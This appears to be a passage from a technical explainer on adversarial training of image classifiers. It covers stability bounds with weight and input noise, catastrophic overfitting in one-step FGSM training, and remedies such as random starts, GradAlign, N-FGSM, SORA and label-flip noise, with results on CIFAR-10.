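The first term doesn't contain n, so more data doesn't reduce it. With 50,000 examples and a million steps, the first term is 1,000η and the second is 20η. Taking far more and far smaller steps could shrink the first term, but the schedule that Xing and colleagues consider has n² steps, or 2.5 billion here, which they call impractical.

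The extra term comes from kinks in the worst-case loss. For linear regression under an L2 attack, that loss is (|r| + ε‖w‖)², as shown earlier, where r is the residual. It has one kink where all the weights are zero and another where r is zero. When r is zero, an attacker can do equal harm by raising or lowering the score, and a tiny change in the weights determines which is worse. Under an L∞ attack, the sum of absolute weights replaces ‖w‖ and adds a kink wherever any single weight is zero, so L∞ training is generally less stable.

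In adversarial training, a single gradient step can move two nearly identical models much further apart. This can happen even with one weight, w, and one training example with input 1 and label 1. With an attack budget of 0.5, the gradient of the worst-case loss is −0.5 just below w = 1 and 1.5 just above it. If two copies of the model have weights of 0.999 and 1.001, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the first up by 0.05 and the second down by 0.15. They are then about 0.2 apart, about 100 times as far as before. (These figures are original calculations.)

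### Noise on the weights and the inputs

At each training step, the method of Xing and colleagues adds Gaussian noise to the weights and the input. It then computes the attack on the noisy input against the noisy weights, and uses the gradient there to update the original weights. The noise is meant to keep training from landing on a point where the loss isn't differentiable.

In the one-weight example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weight makes the average gradient rise gradually through w = 1. The average updates of the two copies then differ by about 0.002 instead of 0.2. The noise also introduces a small bias, because the average gradient is zero at about w = 0.93 instead of w = 1.

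For linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, all with Gaussian inputs, Xing and colleagues prove that noise reduces the upper bound on the distance to order

$$\left(\sqrt{P} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\eta\sqrt{T} + \left(P + \frac{1}{n} + \Delta\right)\eta T$$

Here P is the probability that the noise fails to move training away from a kink, and Δ is the error in computing the attack. If both are negligible, the troublesome term in the earlier example falls from 1,000η to about 4.5η.

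P has to be very small, though. In that example, a P of 0.001 adds 1,000η through the second bracket, which cancels the gain. The theorem shows that P tends to zero as the training set grows, but not that it is small enough for a given data set. Reducing P requires either more noise, which makes the fit less accurate, or smaller steps. The comparison with noise-free training is also indirect, because the lower bound without noise comes from a specially constructed loss rather than from these three models.

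In a simulation of linear regression with ten features and 1,000 examples, Xing and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed between steps, relative to the change in the weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowered the average of this ratio only from 179 to 168, but lowered its 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234. The larger drop in the extreme values supports the mechanism, since it would be expected if noise mainly prevents rare encounters with kinks.

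### Smaller gaps on CIFAR-10

The experiments with deep networks are further from the theory. The noise on the weights followed the method of Rakin, He and Fan. The "noise" on the data was ordinary augmentation (random crops and mirror images), so they don't test random pixel perturbations. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with a budget of 0.5 for L2 or 8/255 for L∞.

| Training | Training images | Test images | Gap |
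|---|---|---|---|
| L2, no augmentation or noise | 97.2 | 55.5 | 41.7 |
| L2, augmentation | 72.5 | 52.7 | 19.8 |
| L2, augmentation and weight noise | 69.3 | 54.7 | 14.6 |
| L∞, augmentation | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| L∞, augmentation and weight noise | 47.9 | 37.6 | 10.3 |
| TRADES (L2), augmentation | 67.6 | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| TRADES (L2), augmentation and weight noise | 65.9 | 61.5 | 4.4 |

With standard L2 training, augmentation halved the gap only by lowering accuracy on the training images, and accuracy on test images fell too. Adding weight noise then raised test accuracy by 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Xing and colleagues count only the gain with TRADES as a real improvement, and say they aim to shrink the gap, not to improve test performance. They don't say whether the weight noise stayed on during testing. If it did, gradient masking could account for some of the improvement.

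### Why the same researchers found no benefit for k-NN

The same three researchers had proved earlier that matched noise gives k-NN no benefit in the limit when perturbations are small. The two results are compatible because the noise serves a different purpose in each.

In adversarial training, the attack determines the training objective, and noise helps the optimiser minimise it. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) rule doesn't learn by gradient steps, so it has no non-smooth points in a loss to avoid. If k is large, the rule is also already stable, because replacing one training point changes the vote share at any input by at most 1/k. Adding noise to the stored points can therefore only change what the rule estimates.

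The two papers also measure success differently. The k-NN result concerns error on perturbed test inputs, while the stability result concerns how much a model depends on individual training examples. A model can become less dependent on individual examples without becoming more robust.

### How one-step training collapses

The stability bound also implies that an inaccurate attack makes training less stable, because the Δ term doesn't shrink with more data. People train with one-step attacks, especially the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), because they take little compute, but they are the least accurate attacks in common use.

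Mądry and colleagues had seen that one-step training can leave a model weak to PGD. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that this weakness often appears suddenly, and named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded an example on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

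FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient of the loss is constant throughout the perturbation budget. This is nearly true early in training. But FGSM training penalises the network only at the point the full step reaches, so the network can lower its training loss by making the loss nonlinear, with a low value at that point and high values elsewhere within the budget. Once this happens, FGSM no longer finds the network's errors, and training stops correcting them.

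Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. Their cosine similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. Catastrophic overfitting doesn't require a deep network, since it also occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters, trained with a budget of 10/255. One of those filters had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71.

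In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network trained with steps of 8/255. Its accuracy was high against FGSM steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so it had learned to resist particular step sizes instead of all changes within the budget. In one run, the gradients began to diverge only about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

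*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an earlier warning sign of the collapse, in which a few attacked training images have a lower loss than the originals. It finds that training that discourages this prevents the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. In this comparison, the one-step perturbation is the trigger.

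### Random starting points

Wong and colleagues proposed starting the attack from a random point. The trainer draws a random change between −ε and ε for each pixel, computes the gradient there, takes an FGSM step of size α, and clips the total change to the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.0%, and to 46.1% with a step of 10/255. The collapse returned with a step of 16/255. Training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for seven-step PGD, which reached 50.7%.

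One suggested explanation for why random starts work is that they expose the network to pixel changes of many sizes within the budget ε, whereas plain FGSM almost always changes each pixel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed. They trained a network against ten-step PGD but forced every pixel change to be exactly plus or minus ε. The network reached 50.6% accuracy, about the same as with ordinary PGD, so the changes don't need to vary in size when the attack is accurate.

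Their own explanation was that random starts merely shorten the perturbation. After clipping, its expected squared L2 length is

$$d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

where d is the number of pixel values. For a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, this gives the same length as plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the loss is roughly a straight line. They trained networks with that shorter step and no noise, stopping before any collapse, and got 45.4% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for random starts and 36.4% for the full step.

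Random starts also stop working at larger budgets. In one set of experiments, plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and random starts up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in longer training, random starts only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts mainly help a network recover from a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM without random starts also stayed robust if training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began.

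Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps gradients similar across the allowed perturbations. It prevented the collapse at every perturbation budget they tested on CIFAR-10 but made training about three times slower.

### Stronger noise without clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, achieved much the same result with noise alone and no extra cost. They treat the noise as a change to the training data rather than as part of the attack, so it doesn't have to stay within the attacker's budget. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

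1. Draw a random change for each pixel between −2ε and 2ε, and add it to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at this noisy image.
3. Move every pixel by ε in the harmful direction.
4. Train on the result with the correct label, without clipping the total change back to the budget.

A pixel can therefore change by up to 3ε. Clipping the total change to ε would undo much of the attack. If ε is 8, the noise raises a pixel by 12, and the attack raises it by another 8, clipping reduces the total from 20 to 8. Clipping the noise alone would also give 8, so the attack has no effect on that pixel.

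The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. Training and testing used the same L∞ budget for each network.

| Budget (× 1/255) | FGSM | Random start | GradAlign | N-FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.1 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| 6 | 56.3 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 46.1 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 45.0 |
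| 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 36.4 | 39.9 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 32.2 |

Noise made almost no difference at small budgets, where plain FGSM already works. At 8/255 and above, it prevented a total loss of robustness, but PGD training was still three to five points better. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, N-FGSM's accuracy fell to 44.4% at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255, so its accuracy under the PGD attack had overestimated its robustness, especially at the largest budget. N-FGSM still did slightly better than GradAlign under both attacks.

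These results show that random starts can't work only by shortening the perturbation. Compared with plain FGSM, the expected squared length is about 0.8 times as large with random starts and 7/3 times as large with N-FGSM. N-FGSM perturbations are therefore the longest of the three methods, yet they don't cause a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that shorter steps are one way to avoid the collapse, and stronger noise is evidently another.

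Noise helped here because it kept the training attack working. When de Jorge and colleagues trained on noise alone, the networks gained robustness only against small attacks. With a budget of ε = 8/255 and a standard step, accuracy stayed at about 48% when the maximum noise was raised from 0.5ε to 2ε. With a step 25% larger, accuracy collapsed at 0.5ε but reached 49.8% at 2ε. The shape of the noise hardly mattered, since Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly identical results.

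N-FGSM's noise level sometimes needs tuning. De Jorge and colleagues had to raise it to 3ε on SVHN with a budget of 12/255, and to 4ε for a larger network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, N-FGSM scored 17.1%, FGSM with random starts 16.5% and plain FGSM 0.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had instead found that random starts collapsed on ImageNet and plain FGSM didn't, but they had not repeated that experiment with different random seeds.

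### Newer alternatives

Teymourian and colleagues support the idea that random variation prevents the collapse. Their method, SORA, starts from a random point and draws a random step size for each pixel, with an upper limit that depends on the recent curvature of the loss. An earlier, simpler method from de Jorge and colleagues multiplied each pixel's change by a random number between 0 and 1 and avoided the collapse at every budget tested. The PGD experiment suggests that random variation may be unnecessary when the attack is accurate, but with a single-step attack it keeps the network from adapting to one fixed endpoint.

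Teymourian and colleagues also argue that existing one-step methods often fail on harder data sets and need tuning for each new data set. N-FGSM needed adjustments on SVHN and with a larger network, which fits that criticism. They used the same settings for SORA in all their experiments.

Changing the attack norm can also prevent catastrophic overfitting, without adding noise. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, link the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. An L∞ step moves every pixel by the full amount, however small its gradient. Their method adjusts the norm during training, moving it closer to L2 when the gradient is concentrated. In their experiments, L2 training with a budget of 32/255 stayed stable. De Jorge and colleagues did see collapses under L2 attacks, but mostly at budgets much larger than researchers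 normally use, and N-FGSM prevented those too.

### Random label flips

Noise on the inputs doesn't cure robust overfitting, a slower problem in which robust accuracy on test images declines while accuracy on training images keeps rising. In a longer training run, N-FGSM never collapsed, but its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% at the end. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reduced this decline by adding noise to the labels instead. Flipping labels only while computing the attack lowered robustness, because attacking a cat image labeled "dog" makes it look less like a dog, which pushes it away from the decision boundary. Flipping labels only while updating the weights reduced robust overfitting. The method flips a random share of the labels before each pass through the data, uses the flipped labels for both steps, and raises the share whenever robust accuracy on held-out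 images drops. Added to a leading variant of TRADES on CIFAR-10, it improved clean accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without reducing robustness under AutoAttack.
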